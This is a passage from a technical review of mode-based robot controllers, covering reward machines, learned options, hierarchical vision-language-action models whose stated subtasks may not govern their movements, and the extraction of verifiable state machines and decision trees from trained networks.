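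The learned stages may also be unstable. Parac and colleagues describe a task that ends when the robot visits either A or B. Prob-IRM can alternate forever between a reward machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B, because ignoring the rarer case is penalized less than adding a rule for it. This is unlikely to matter in practice because each change needs more new runs than the last. In their example, the hundredth change would take about half a billion new runs.

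All of these methods need somebody to supply the events. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) infers both the events and the reward machine's structure from an expert's behaviour. If the expert behaves differently on the same square after two different histories, those histories must have led to different stages. The program collects pairs of such histories and searches for a labelling function and transitions that lead the two histories in each pair to different stages.

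In one task on a grid of 16 squares, the expert patrolled four rooms in order. From histories of up to nine steps, the program inferred which squares belonged to which room and how the stages followed each other. It found 36 solutions, which differed only in the numbering of the stages and rooms. The full set of pairs numbered 414 million and took up nearly 25 gigabytes. A version that selected informative histories to query needed only 292,000 pairs and half the time.

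The method isn't ready for robots. It assumes the program knows the expert's probability of taking each action after any short history, which is much more than anyone could learn from watching a few runs. Its theoretical guarantee requires histories of up to |S| × u² steps, where |S| is the number of squares and u is the largest number of stages allowed. For the patrol task with four stages, that is 16 × 4² = 256 steps. The method also doesn't name the stages, so a person has to work out that stage 3 means "go to room D".

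### Stages from a language model, events from a camera

Parac and Ardon used a language model to write the reward machine and used a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, as the labelling function. They used Gemma-4-31B for both.

They wrote 12 tasks in plain English, such as "Open both the drawer and the window", and had the model generate ten reward machines for each. Of these 120, 114 were equivalent to reward machines written by experts. The other six were malformed, so a program could probably have caught them. When the experts supplied the list of events, all 120 were correct. It is therefore reasonable to use a language model to write reward machines for short tasks, and a person can still read and check them.

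The events were harder to get right. The table below shows average success rates for some of the tasks. All of these policies were trained with the experts' reward machines, so the success rates don't reflect errors in generating reward machines.

| Task | Whole task judged by the vision model | Reward machine, events from the vision model | Reward machine, perfect events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit three triangles in order, on a grid | 14% | 100% | 100% |
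| Open a drawer and a window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Close both and lock them | 9% | 53% | 97% |
| Pick up three balls and no boxes, in 3D | 18% | 56% | 58% |

The vision model did much better when it only had to identify events in single images and the reward machine kept track of progress. In the locking task, the model often failed to recognise a closed drawer or window, which accounts for nearly all of the lost performance. In the 3D task, it identified events accurately enough, and the failures came from the policies.

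Parac and Ardon made the system more tolerant of errors by including physical facts in the reward machine. For instance, a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, so a mistaken "drawer open" label has no effect while the drawer is locked. This version succeeded on the drawer-and-window task 98 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent when the system accepted every label as correct. It needs the vision model's error rates for each event, which the researchers estimated from correctly labelled runs, so it still requires some manual or privileged labelling.

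### Conditions on raw measurements

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) removes the labelling function and defines switching conditions directly on the robot's observations. A symbolic reward machine checks whether the robot's coordinates are in a certain range, such as x between 5 and 6, instead of waiting for an event called "office".

Their program can learn these conditions. It starts with a single stage and compares the reward it predicts with the reward the robot receives. Whenever the two differ, it adds the run to a list and uses a constraint solver to find the reward machine with the fewest stages that fits every run on the list. The user specifies only the general form of a condition, here a range for each coordinate, and the solver fills in the numbers.

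In one task, the robot had to visit two offices in order and return to its starting point. On a grid, the learned reward machine was equivalent to the true one for every run that could occur. In a continuous version of the same building, which was 15 units wide, the learned edges of one office were off by up to about 0.002 units because no run had ended in the thin strips between the learned and true edges. The robot still performed well, and a person could easily recognise the office from the learned numbers, but a proof about the learned reward machine would not quite apply to the real task.

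As in the noise experiments, an explicit record of the stage worked better than a longer memory. A standard learner given the last 100 observations did worse than learners with either kind of reward machine.

This approach works when the observations are already meaningful quantities such as coordinates. A robot with a camera still needs something like a labelling function, because a range of brightness values for each pixel can't usefully describe a cup of coffee.

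### Tasks that require counting

A reward machine has a fixed number of stages, which limits the tasks it can describe. It can distinguish two histories only if a regular expression (a pattern built from sequences, alternatives and repetition) can. It can describe tasks with loops or a flexible order, and rules such as "never step on a decoration". It can also count up to a fixed limit, since a task that requires five coffees can have a stage for each one.

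A reward machine has a finite number of stages, so it can't count without a limit. Suppose a robot collects any number of empty cups and must then return exactly that many full ones. If the reward machine has ten stages, at least two of the eleven counts from 0 to 10 must lead to the same stage. It can't distinguish those counts from then on, so it will either accept a wrong delivery or reject a right one.

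Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest giving the learner an external memory but leave this to future work. Adding a counter to the reward machine would solve the cup problem but lose some of the advantages of having few stages. Each value of the counter acts as another stage, so a learner could no longer update every stage after each step. Proofs also become harder. A machine with two unlimited counters can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a machine will ever halt.

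An earlier design by Zhou and Li, also called a symbolic reward machine, goes further by letting both the conditions and the rewards depend on the robot's entire history, which makes counting easy. But Krug and Neider object that a reward function with access to the whole history could specify the task without any stages, and the stage would then no longer show how far the task had progressed.

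## Options: learned sub-policies and robots that state their next step

The hierarchical method for reward machines trains one option for each move between stages, so the task description determines which options exist. Without a reward machine, engineers can write options by hand, and researchers have tried to learn them from reward alone. Many current robots use a similar design, in which a model writes the next step as a short sentence and a network turns the sentence into motion. The active option or sentence is an explicit mode in all of these designs, but it is informative only if it corresponds to something definite in the robot's behaviour.

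### The three parts of an option

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines an option as a tuple ⟨I, π, β⟩. I is the set of states where the option may start, π is its sub-policy, and β gives, for each state, the probability that the option ends there.

For example, an option for docking with a battery charger might start only where the robot can see the charger, and end once the robot has docked or lost sight of it. The higher-level policy picks another option only when the current one ends. An ordinary action counts as an option that always ends after one step.

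The current option is the mode, and the controller has to store it, as the parking machine does. For instance, the same arm position may require different actions depending on whether the robot is picking up an object or putting it down. The ending rules and the higher-level policy together form the switching rule.

### The value of an option that takes three steps

Q-learning needs only a small change to work with options. If option o starts in state s and ends k steps later in state s′, the update is

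Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α × (r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o))

Here r is the discounted reward collected while the option ran, and the maximum is over the options available in s′.

Suppose an option takes three steps with a reward of −1 for each, and γ is 0.9. Then r = −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. If the best option in the new state has an estimated value of −2, the update multiplies that value by 0.9³ = 0.729, so the target is −2.71 + 0.729 × (−2), or about −4.17. With α = 0.5, an estimate that started at 0 would move to about −2.08.

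Sutton and colleagues tried this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a third of moves go in the wrong direction. They wrote two options for each room, one to reach each hallway. With the goal in a hallway, planning with these options found an optimal policy after two rounds of updates. Planning with ordinary moves extended the region of accurate values by only one square per round.

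The options were less useful when the goal was in the middle of a room. A robot that could use only the hallway options reached the goal only if it happened to cross it on the way to a hallway, and in the long run it did worse than a robot with ordinary moves. Adding ordinary moves to the options solved this. Options can make planning and learning faster, but they can't improve on the best policy that uses ordinary moves, and a restricted set of options may not match it.

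A robot can get some flexibility back by interrupting its options. At each step it compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is better. Sutton and colleagues proved that this doesn't make the policy worse, provided the values are accurate. However, an engineer can then no longer predict when an option will end from its written rule alone, such as "ends at the hallway". The engineer would also need the value estimates, which may come from a neural network.

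### Learning the options as well

Handwritten options are easy to understand, but the designer has to know in advance which ones will be useful. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) introduced a way to learn the sub-policies together with the rules for when each one ends. The designer chooses the number of options, and every option can start in any state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a survey, notes that the method needs no subgoals or extra rewards, and that its developers tested it on a four-room grid, a pinball task and Atari games.

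The "critic" in the name is a set of value estimates, which the program updates quickly. Those estimates then guide two slower updates. One makes a sub-policy more likely to take actions that lead to high values. The other adjusts the ending rule using the advantage of the current option,

A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s)

where V(s) is the expected value of choosing an option afresh. As *Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains, the option becomes less likely to end in s if its advantage is positive. If its advantage is negative, it becomes more likely to end there.

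### Options that end at once and options that never end

Learned options often degenerate. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes how the options may shrink until each lasts a single step, or one option may grow until it handles the whole task. Either way, the result is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The update for the ending rule can produce both failures. Suppose, for example, that two options have values of 6 and 4 in some state.

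If the higher-level policy always picks the better option, V(s) is 6. The better option has an advantage of 0 and the other has −2, so the update can make an option more likely to end but never less likely. The estimates are also noisy, so a different option may look slightly better at each step, and the options get shorter.

Suppose the higher-level policy picks the better option 90 percent of the time and the other the rest of the time. V(s) is then 5.8, and the better option has an advantage of 0.2, so it becomes less likely to end. If the same option has the higher value in every state, it may eventually stop ending at all, leaving the other with too little training to catch up.

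Options can also disappear for a more general reason. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points out that ordinary actions are enough to solve any Markov decision process optimally, so training for reward alone creates no lasting incentive to keep options.

### Making options last

One remedy is to penalize switching. *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) uses a deliberation cost η, which the program adds to the advantage when it updates the rule for ending an option. An option then tends to continue unless choosing again is better by more than η. With η = 0.5, an option valued at 5.7 continues even if the best alternative is valued at 6. In the paper's tests, options lasted longer and ended at intersections, where the agent had to choose a direction.

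Someone still has to choose the cost η. If it is too small, the options may become shorter again, and if it is too large, even a poor option will keep running. In the example with values of 6 and 4, a cost of 3 would keep the weaker option running. The cost also doesn't require the options to differ from each other.

*The Termination Critic* (2019) instead trains options to end in predictable places. This kept the options from all becoming the same sub-policy, even though they were trained on the same reward. The method suits options that take a robot to a particular place, such as a doorway, but not skills the robot might use anywhere, such as keeping its balance.

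*Coagent Networks Revisited* (2020) argues that the original update for the ending rule was incorrect and proposes adjusting a "termination temperature". On one task, learning required a second option even though a single option could apparently do everything, so an option can be necessary during training and have no clear role afterward.

None of these remedies guarantees that an option's name will mean anything to a person. In ACAS Xu, "weak right" always means the same rate of turn, whichever network chose it. But "option 3" might take a robot toward the door in one room and away from it in another, and more training could change what it does without changing its name. If options 1 and 3 are nearly identical, a switch between them makes no visible difference. Options with predictable endings are somewhat more informative, because an observer can learn where the robot is likely to end up,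 though not how it will get there.

### Subtasks in words

Many current robots have modes with more informative names. They use vision-language-action models, which are networks that take camera images and an instruction and output movements. Developers usually build them from a model already trained on images and text. In the hierarchical version, a high-level model writes a subtask such as "pick up the cup", and a low-level model carries it out. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, splits the policy into two factors, which we can write as

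p(A, z) = p_low(A | images, joint positions, z) × p_high(z | images, instruction)

where z is the subtask and A is a short sequence of movements. In other designs z is a path, a picture of the goal or a motion command.

The subtask resembles the name of an option, but it has no separate set of starting states, and it may simply end after a fixed time. The systems below differ in when they update the subtask and what other inputs the low-level model receives.

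| System | Who writes the subtask | When it changes | Other instructions the low-level model gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi Robot | A separate model | Reconsidered every second, or when the user speaks | None |
| π0.5 | The same model that acts | Reconsidered less often than the movements | None |
| π0.7 | A separate high-level policy or a person | When either gives a new subtask | The overall task, pictures of the goal, and labels for speed and quality |
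| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | A separate planning model | When the planner judges the step complete | The action model's own written reasoning |

*Hi Robot* (2025) tested its system on clearing tables, making sandwiches and shopping for groceries, running each method 20 times per task. A human evaluator, who didn't know which method was running, judged whether each command suited the user's request and the scene. Hi Robot's accuracy was on average more than 40 percent higher than that of GPT-4o, a much larger general-purpose model, in the same role. When an expert gave the commands instead, the low-level model carried them out almost flawlessly.

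This is encouraging, but it doesn't directly measure whether the robot carries out its stated subtask. The accuracy score compares the command with the user's request, regardless of the motion that follows. The expert also chose commands that seemed likely to succeed, so the near-flawless execution may not extend to commands the high-level model writes.

### Removing the stated subtask

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, built π0.5 to tidy homes it had never seen. In *π0.5* (2025), a single network first writes the subtask and then produces the movements. The second step doesn't receive the overall task, so an instruction such as "clean the bedroom" can affect the movements only through the subtask.

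The developers compared several ways of choosing subtasks for household tasks in mock homes. The full model did best, even better than a version in which a human expert chose the subtasks. A version that had learned from examples of subtasks but didn't write any while running came second. A version trained without subtask examples did much worse, and one that used GPT-4 to choose subtasks did worst.

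Much of the benefit therefore comes from training on subtasks rather than from stating them at run time. The comparison measures how much stating a subtask helps, not whether the robot follows it. In the version without stated subtasks, the developers gave the low-level step the overall task instead, so it still had an instruction to follow. A robot could therefore follow every stated subtask and still gain little from them.

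In another, more relevant test, people told the robot which object to take from a kitchen counter, and the developers counted how often it chose that object. The robot chose correctly more often as the number of locations in its training data rose from 3 to 104, though it improved more slowly with unfamiliar kinds of object. However, this test measures how well the robot follows human instructions, and its own subtasks may be easier or harder to follow.

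The subtask can also switch back and forth. The developers report that the model was sometimes distracted and opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away. A display of the current subtask would have been accurate each time, but it wouldn't have shown why the subtask kept changing.

### Instructions that contradict habit

If a robot has always done the same thing in a scene, its movements may match the subtask without depending on it. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *π0.7* by asking Physical Intelligence's newer robot model to reverse familiar tasks. In training, the robot had put trash in the trash bin and dishes in a separate bin, so they asked it to put the dishes in the trash bin and the trash in the dish bin. They also asked it to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the training data only showed food being moved from the fridge to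 the microwave.

Earlier models struggled with both tasks, and π0.7 did much better, which is good evidence that instructions can override its learned habits. For the fridge task, the robot needed pictures of the goal as well as language instructions. A separate image model generates these pictures from the subtask and the current camera view, making a new one when the subtask changes or after four seconds.

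Because of these pictures, the written subtask describes the mode less completely. Two robots with the subtask "open the fridge door" might move differently because one robot's picture shows a hand on the top of the handle and the other's shows it on the bottom. The system also generates pictures while the robot keeps moving, so the robot may briefly have a new subtask and an old picture.

π0.7 also gives the low-level model the overall task, which π0.5 withheld. A prompt might contain both "peel vegetables" and "pick up the peeler". The extra context may improve performance, but the low-level model can now act on the overall task and disregard the subtask. Its developers sometimes leave out parts of the prompt during training, so the model learns to work without a subtask at all.

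Ai and colleagues report success rates often above 90 percent on tasks from the training data, and between 60 and 80 percent on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Free text also makes the robot easier to teach. A person can talk it through loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, and the developers can then train a high-level policy on those instructions. With that policy, the robots did about as well on their own as they had with a coach.

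### Planning and thinking in Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) uses two layers of text, one written by a planning model and one by an action model. Given the task "pack the suitcase for a trip to London", the planning model might check the weather and output an instruction to pack the rain jacket. The action model breaks this instruction into segments lasting a few seconds, such as picking the jacket up from the wardrobe. It may then write smaller steps, such as "move the gripper to the left", before it moves.

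The robots made considerably more progress on tasks with several steps when this written reasoning was turned on. The developers also say that people can read the reasoning to predict what the robot will do next, which would make it safer. They support this with qualitative evidence, such as examples of the text alongside the robot's movements. The better performance doesn't show that the text makes the robot predictable, because text can help a robot act without accurately describing its next action.

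Google DeepMind (2026) released a second generation in July 2026. According to Hansen and Xu, in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the new planner can hand its steps to any lower-level vision-language-action model. Anyone who changes the action model would need to repeat any test of how well it follows the planner's text, because the results for one model wouldn't apply to another.

*τ0-VLA* (2026) has a similar structure. Its high-level model keeps a memory of what the robot has done and can use extra computing time to choose a subtask. That may produce better subtasks, but the low-level model still has to carry them out.

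### When the plan is right and the movement is wrong

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the gap between a robot's written plan and its movements. The simulated robot writes a list of steps, notes which are finished, and states the next one. On familiar tasks, the text was correct every time, and most failures came from movements that didn't follow it. In one example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the robot picked up the cream cheese.

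Their method, SEAL, checks the movements against the plan before the robot acts:

1. The model proposes ten possible sequences of movements for the current step.
2. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence.
3. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the written step, and the robot executes the first sequence that passes.

SEAL succeeded on 94 to 97 percent of familiar tasks, and checking the movements accounted for an 8 percent improvement. On new combinations of familiar skills, it outperformed earlier methods by up to 15 percent. With a different camera angle and background, it succeeded only 45 percent of the time, but was still well ahead of the other methods.

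These results show that a correct announcement can precede the wrong movement. They don't show how often the model pursues a different goal, because a robot that reaches for the soup and drops it fails the check just like one that picks up the cream cheese. The check also depends on an accurate simulator, and a real robot would need a learned substitute. SEAL resembles the monitor in a Simplex system, except that no verified controller takes over if all ten proposals are bad.

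### Testing whether the text affects the action

Another approach is to cut the text short. *Fast ECoT* (2025) studies robots that write several lines of reasoning before each action. It makes the model act after only some of the lines and measures how much this action differs from the one it takes after all of them. A large difference means that the missing lines affected the action.

The difference was small when the model wrote no reasoning, so the text had little effect on the action. The paper suggests this is because the robot model was adapted from one that acted without reasoning. The text also had less effect in a faster version that wrote its reasoning in the background, probably because the text lagged behind the robot's situation.

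This method measures how much a robot's actions depend on the text, not whether they match it. If the text "move left" made a robot move sharply right, the text would have a large effect and still be misleading.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, propose a stricter standard for self-driving cars. Before the car moves, its model describes the scene, gives a reason and names a manoeuvre. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car should turn right, and nothing in the original camera image should cause it to stay in its lane. They consider this standard too impractical to use directly as a training objective.

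They first compared two versions of an existing driving model on 200 scenes. One version had extra reinforcement learning to improve its driving. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning fitted the scene. The extra training often brought the planned path closer to an expert's, even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse. This is a small study with one annotator, but it shows why a model that drives better doesn't necessarily give better explanations.

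Foutter and colleagues then trained a separate model to score whether the scene, the reasoning, the manoeuvre and the planned path were consistent, and used its scores as a reward. This improved their measure of faithfulness by 4 percent over the best existing alignment method and by 18 percent over training on path error alone. They also edited images to make artificial scenes, for instance by removing a fallen tree blocking the lane. Their model responded to such changes 1.6 times as well as a leading alternative.

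Neither result proves that the stated manoeuvre controls the car. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could produce perfectly consistent text yet compute its path some other way. The edited images don't rule this out, because removing the tree changes the input to both the text and the path. Both could change correctly even if the text had no influence on the path.

Changing the subtask text while keeping the image the same would separate their effects on the robot's actions, and this is much easier to do in a test than as a training objective. With a cup and a plate on the table, a tester could replace the robot's subtask "pick up the cup" with "pick up the plate" and count how often the hand goes to the plate. Both choices have to be plausible, since a robot facing only a cup will probably pick it up whatever the text is. No published experiment seems to report this count for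 subtasks that household robots write for themselves, and the nearest equivalent is the set of reversed tasks for π0.7.

Training can also directly target the match between text and movement, as *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (2026) proposes. Its low-level model is trained on correct subtasks but has to use generated ones when deployed. The model also receives the original instruction, so a test would have to check whether it follows the instruction or the subtask when they conflict.

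### Fixed lists and free text

Earlier language-model planners, such as SayCan, chose from skills that engineers had defined. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that such systems make high-level decisions easy to interpret but depend on those predefined skills. Newer systems learn subtasks from demonstrations and can output almost any text.

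With a fixed list of modes, an analyst can start by examining each one. The proof for the racing car covered five modes, and ACAS Xu has five advisories. But a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10¹⁵ five-word subtasks, and checking one per second would take about 32 million years. Most of them are nonsense, but a robot may still receive one. Hi Robot reports that GPT-4o, when given a list of common skills to choose from, still produced commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle". A prompt can ask a model to keep to the list but can't enforce it, so ordinary code would have to reject anything that isn't on the list.

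Free text also makes it unclear what counts as one mode. "Pick up the cup" and "grab the mug" may lead to the same movements, while "put it away" means different things in different rooms. An analyst could test thousands of phrases and still know little about how the robot will respond to a new one.

Limiting π0.7 to a fixed list would remove much of the flexibility that lets people coach it through new tasks. A compromise is to give the explanation in free text but choose the decision from a fixed list, as Foutter and colleagues' driving model does with manoeuvres such as "yield" and "lane keeping". Engineers could then state a property for each manoeuvre, for example that the car never speeds up while yielding. Proving it would still mean analysing a very large network that takes camera images as input, whereas the racing car's small networks take only 21 distances.

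## Extracting a state machine from a trained network

The designs so far all give a controller its modes before or during training. An engineer who already has a good network can instead extract a simpler controller from its behaviour without changing the network, so training can use whatever kind of network works best. Building modes in is worth the extra work only if it offers something that extraction doesn't.

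### Copying a network into a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. Each input goes through a series of tests, such as whether a ball is moving faster than some threshold, until it reaches a leaf that gives the action.

1. Run the trained network and record each situation it meets, along with its action.
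2. Give each situation s a weight, max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), which is the difference in value between the best and worst actions.
3. Sample situations in proportion to their weights, and fit a tree to the sample.
4. Run the tree. For each situation it gets into, record what the network would have done, and add this to the data.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the tree that performs best.

Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 9.8 in one situation, and 10 and 0 in another. The weights are 0.2 and 10, so the second situation is 50 times as likely to be sampled, and the tree uses more of its questions to choose the right action there. The weighting is crude, though. If three actions are worth 10, 9.9 and 0, the situation gets nearly the maximum weight even if the tree is only likely to confuse the first two, which would lose just 0.1.

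For the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves) that got the perfect score of 21. Without the weights, a perfect tree needed 7,967 nodes. Balancing a pole on a moving cart took only three nodes (one question and two leaves). But the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, needed 9,757 nodes to score 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189. A tree that size is too large for anyone to read. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves roughly matched their networks on most tasks but scored much lower on the half-cheetah and a walking robot.

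Large trees can still be useful for proofs. Bastani and colleagues tried to prove a closed-loop property of a 31-node tree, that it never loses a simplified Pong in which a wall replaces the opponent. They only had to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, because the same argument then repeats for a game of any length. The software found a counterexample in which the paddle wavers near the edge of the screen and misses the ball. They added one question at the top of the tree to choose a safer action there, and the software then completed the proof in under five seconds.

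### Turning a network's memory into states

VIPER's trees have no memory, so they can't store a mode. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018), Koul, Fern and Greydanus extracted state machines from recurrent networks that play Atari games.

1. Train a recurrent network to play, then record its memory values and the features it computes from the screen.
2. Train two small networks, one for the memory and one for the features, to compress these numbers into a code and reconstruct them. Each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1.
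3. Insert both into the original network, so that everything it remembers or sees passes through a code. If the score drops, retrain the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Play again and record which memory code follows which. Each distinct memory code becomes a state of the machine, with its own action.
5. Merge states where possible to get the smallest equivalent machine.

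A memory code with 64 units has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but a network playing Pong used fewer than 400 of them. The ranges below cover four code sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
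| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

The losses in the last two games came from rare situations that the codes reproduced badly. In Breakout, the player has to press a button after clearing the first board, but the machine never pressed it, so the game timed out. VIPER's weights are meant to prevent this kind of error, but Koul and colleagues' method weights all recorded situations equally.

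### What the small machines mean

In the three-state Pong machine, each observation led to the same action whatever the current state, so the network didn't seem to need its memory. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* that such machines were hard to interpret, because merging had put very different moments of the game into the same state. They went back to the unmerged machines and looked for decision points, the states where the next state depends on the screen. They then removed branches one at a time and kept each change if the score held up.

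Removing every branch from the extracted state machine did not lower its score in any of the seven Atari games studied. The remaining machine played a fixed sequence of actions without using the screen as input. In Pong, the network had been switching between nearly identical routines because the ball started in a very slightly different place in odd and even rounds.

One analysis found that Pong needs no memory, and the other found that it needs no observations. Both can be right because these versions of the games are deterministic. If the player acts the same way, the same picture always appears at the same step, so either the picture or a count of steps is enough to choose the action. The recorded runs can't show what the network would do if the picture didn't match the step count. A machine extracted from them may therefore be a poor guide to the network's behaviour in a new situation,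 even if it gets a perfect score.

The method was more informative on tasks with random starts. When the task was balancing a pole on a cart, the pruned machine had two main states, push left and push right, and it switched from left to right when the pole's velocity passed a clear threshold. But the machine for the lunar lander task still had 184 decision points after pruning, and the method didn't produce readable machines for randomised Atari games.

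### When a proof carries over

If the extracted machine replaces the network, a proof about the machine applies to the controller in use, but that controller may perform worse than the network did. If the network stays in control, neither a proof nor a counterexample for the machine automatically applies to it. For example, the missed ball in simplified Pong was a fault in the tree but not in the original network, though Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

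A bound on how much the network and the extracted machine disagree can extend a proof about the machine to the network. Suppose someone extracts the once-a-minute thermostat from a network, with its thresholds of 19 and 21 degrees, and proves that it keeps the room between 18.8 and 21.5. Suppose they also prove that the network always has the heating on at 18.9 or below and off at 21.1 or above. The same argument then shows that the network keeps the room between 18.7 and 21.6. A bound on the average disagreement wouldn't be enough, because a network that agrees with the machine 99.9 percent of the time could still leave the heating on for ten minutes in a row at 22 degrees.

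*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extracts state machines from recurrent policies so that verification tools can analyse them. The state machines are matched to the networks' decisions only on sampled runs, which does not bound how much the two can differ on other runs.

In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) train networks to do arithmetic on a grid of symbols, reading one cell at a time, writing a symbol and moving. The networks learn from an expert's observations and actions, without seeing its internal states. The researchers then extract a state machine from each network and prove that it carries out the expert's algorithm on inputs of any length. GPT-6 Astra wrote the eight proofs, which cover addition, multiplication and a program that can simulate any Turing machine.

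Testing could not have established this. Papazov and colleagues prove that no algorithm can take any two such controllers and calculate how long the tests must be to guarantee that the two always agree. They also built a 14-state controller for binary addition that matches the expert on every input of up to three digits, the longest used in training, but stops too early on longer ones.

They have two ways to extract a machine, and each needs its own assumption before the proof applies to the network.

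One extraction method groups nearby values of the network's memory into states, using smaller groups if the resulting transitions conflict. A proof about the extracted state machine also holds for the network if no future run would change the graph of states and transitions. In one example the graph stopped changing after 23 runs, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a later change.

The second uses a network whose memory is a list of probabilities, one for each state. Further training pushes these probabilities toward 0 and 1, and the machine then takes the most likely transition each time. Here the condition for the proof to carry over is

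μ > ε + 2ρ

where μ is the smallest lead that the right action has over any other when the memory is exactly in one state, ε is the furthest the memory ever strays from that state, and ρ is the largest rounding error in a score. For example, if the memory is (0.97, 0.02, 0.01) instead of (1, 0, 0), it has strayed by 0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.06. Each score is a probability, so this can reduce the right action's lead by at most 0.06. Rounding can lower the right action's score by ρ and raise a rival's by the same amount. With ρ = 0.01, a lead of more than 0.08 is therefore enough.

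The bound ε has to hold at every step of every run, which is difficult to guarantee. Training reduced the unwanted probabilities to about one in ten million, but the longest simulation test lasted over 15 million steps, so in the worst case even errors this small could add up. Longer training reduced the probabilities to the smallest positive numbers the computer can represent, which should make the accumulated error negligible in any practical run. However, Papazov and colleagues still assume the uniform bound rather than prove it.

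These tasks are also unusually favourable because the symbols on the grid are exact. A robot's camera would add errors that the condition doesn't cover.

### Discovering the modes, then building them in

An intermediate approach is to extract a state machine from data and then make it part of the controller. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (Pan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms with a method called ENAP.

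1. An image network turns each camera picture and arm position into a list of features. A clustering program groups similar features, and each group becomes a symbol.
2. A recurrent network summarises the history of symbols and actions at each moment. Its training pulls summaries together while the symbol stays the same and pushes them apart when it changes.
3. An adapted version of L*, a classic algorithm for learning state machines, starts with one mode and looks up what happened next in the demonstrations. If the next summary is unlike that of any existing mode, it becomes a new mode.
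4. The program checks the machine against test runs. If the machine can't account for a run, the program adds modes from that run and tries again.

Each transition stores the average action recorded for it in the demonstrations. When the robot runs, the state machine supplies this average for the current mode and symbol, and a second network adds a correction based on the mode and the camera image. The next symbol then helps select the next mode. Training alternates between improving the networks and re-extracting the state machine from the improved features.

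On three real-robot tasks, ENAP succeeded in 88, 94 and 94 percent of attempts. A fine-tuned π0.5, which has almost 150 times as many parameters, succeeded in 59, 76 and 65 percent. The exact percentages fit 17 attempts per task, so the first result would be 15 successes against 10. In simulation, ENAP stacked two cubes in 76 percent of attempts and inserted a peg in 63 percent, compared with 74 and 53 percent for the best single-network policies.

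These comparisons change the image network as well as adding modes, but two others keep it the same. ENAP did about as well as a specialised policy that was already good at both simulated tasks when it used that policy's image network (98.8 against 98.3 percent on one task, and 85.6 against 86.7 on the other). When it used the image network of FLOWER, a general robot model, it completed a five-step task 97 percent of the time, against FLOWER's 91, and a harder one 28 percent, against 16. So the modes seem to help on long tasks and do little harm elsewhere.

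The modes are explicit but less interpretable than the diagrams suggest. Their names come from a language model that was shown typical images. The symbols that trigger a switch come from a neural network, and different image networks produced different state machines for the same peg task. ENAP also doesn't limit the size of the correction to a mode's stored average action, so that average doesn't determine what the arm will do. Pan and colleagues offer no safety proof.

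### Built-in and extracted structure on the same task

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, compared the two approaches directly for decision trees. They calculated the best possible tree of a given size and compared it with VIPER's. VIPER's trees did significantly worse when they had to be small, because a small tree can't copy everything a complicated policy does, and VIPER uses some of the tree's questions on situations the tree would never reach. Trees with only seven questions could come close to the best unrestricted policy in 8 of 13 tasks.

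This calculation needs a complete model of the task and becomes very slow as the task grows. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was practical for up to about 10,000 states and took hours to overtake VIPER on tic-tac-toe. The paper's own method is faster but still needs the model.

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) avoided this requirement by training trees with ordinary reinforcement learning. They compared these trees with ones that a simplified version of VIPER extracted from a network.

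| Task | Network | Tree trained directly | Extracted tree, depth 5 | Extracted tree, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 |
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 |
| Mountain car | 95 | 94 | 97 | 96 |
| Average number of nodes, all tasks | | 50.5 | 60.3 | 291.6 |

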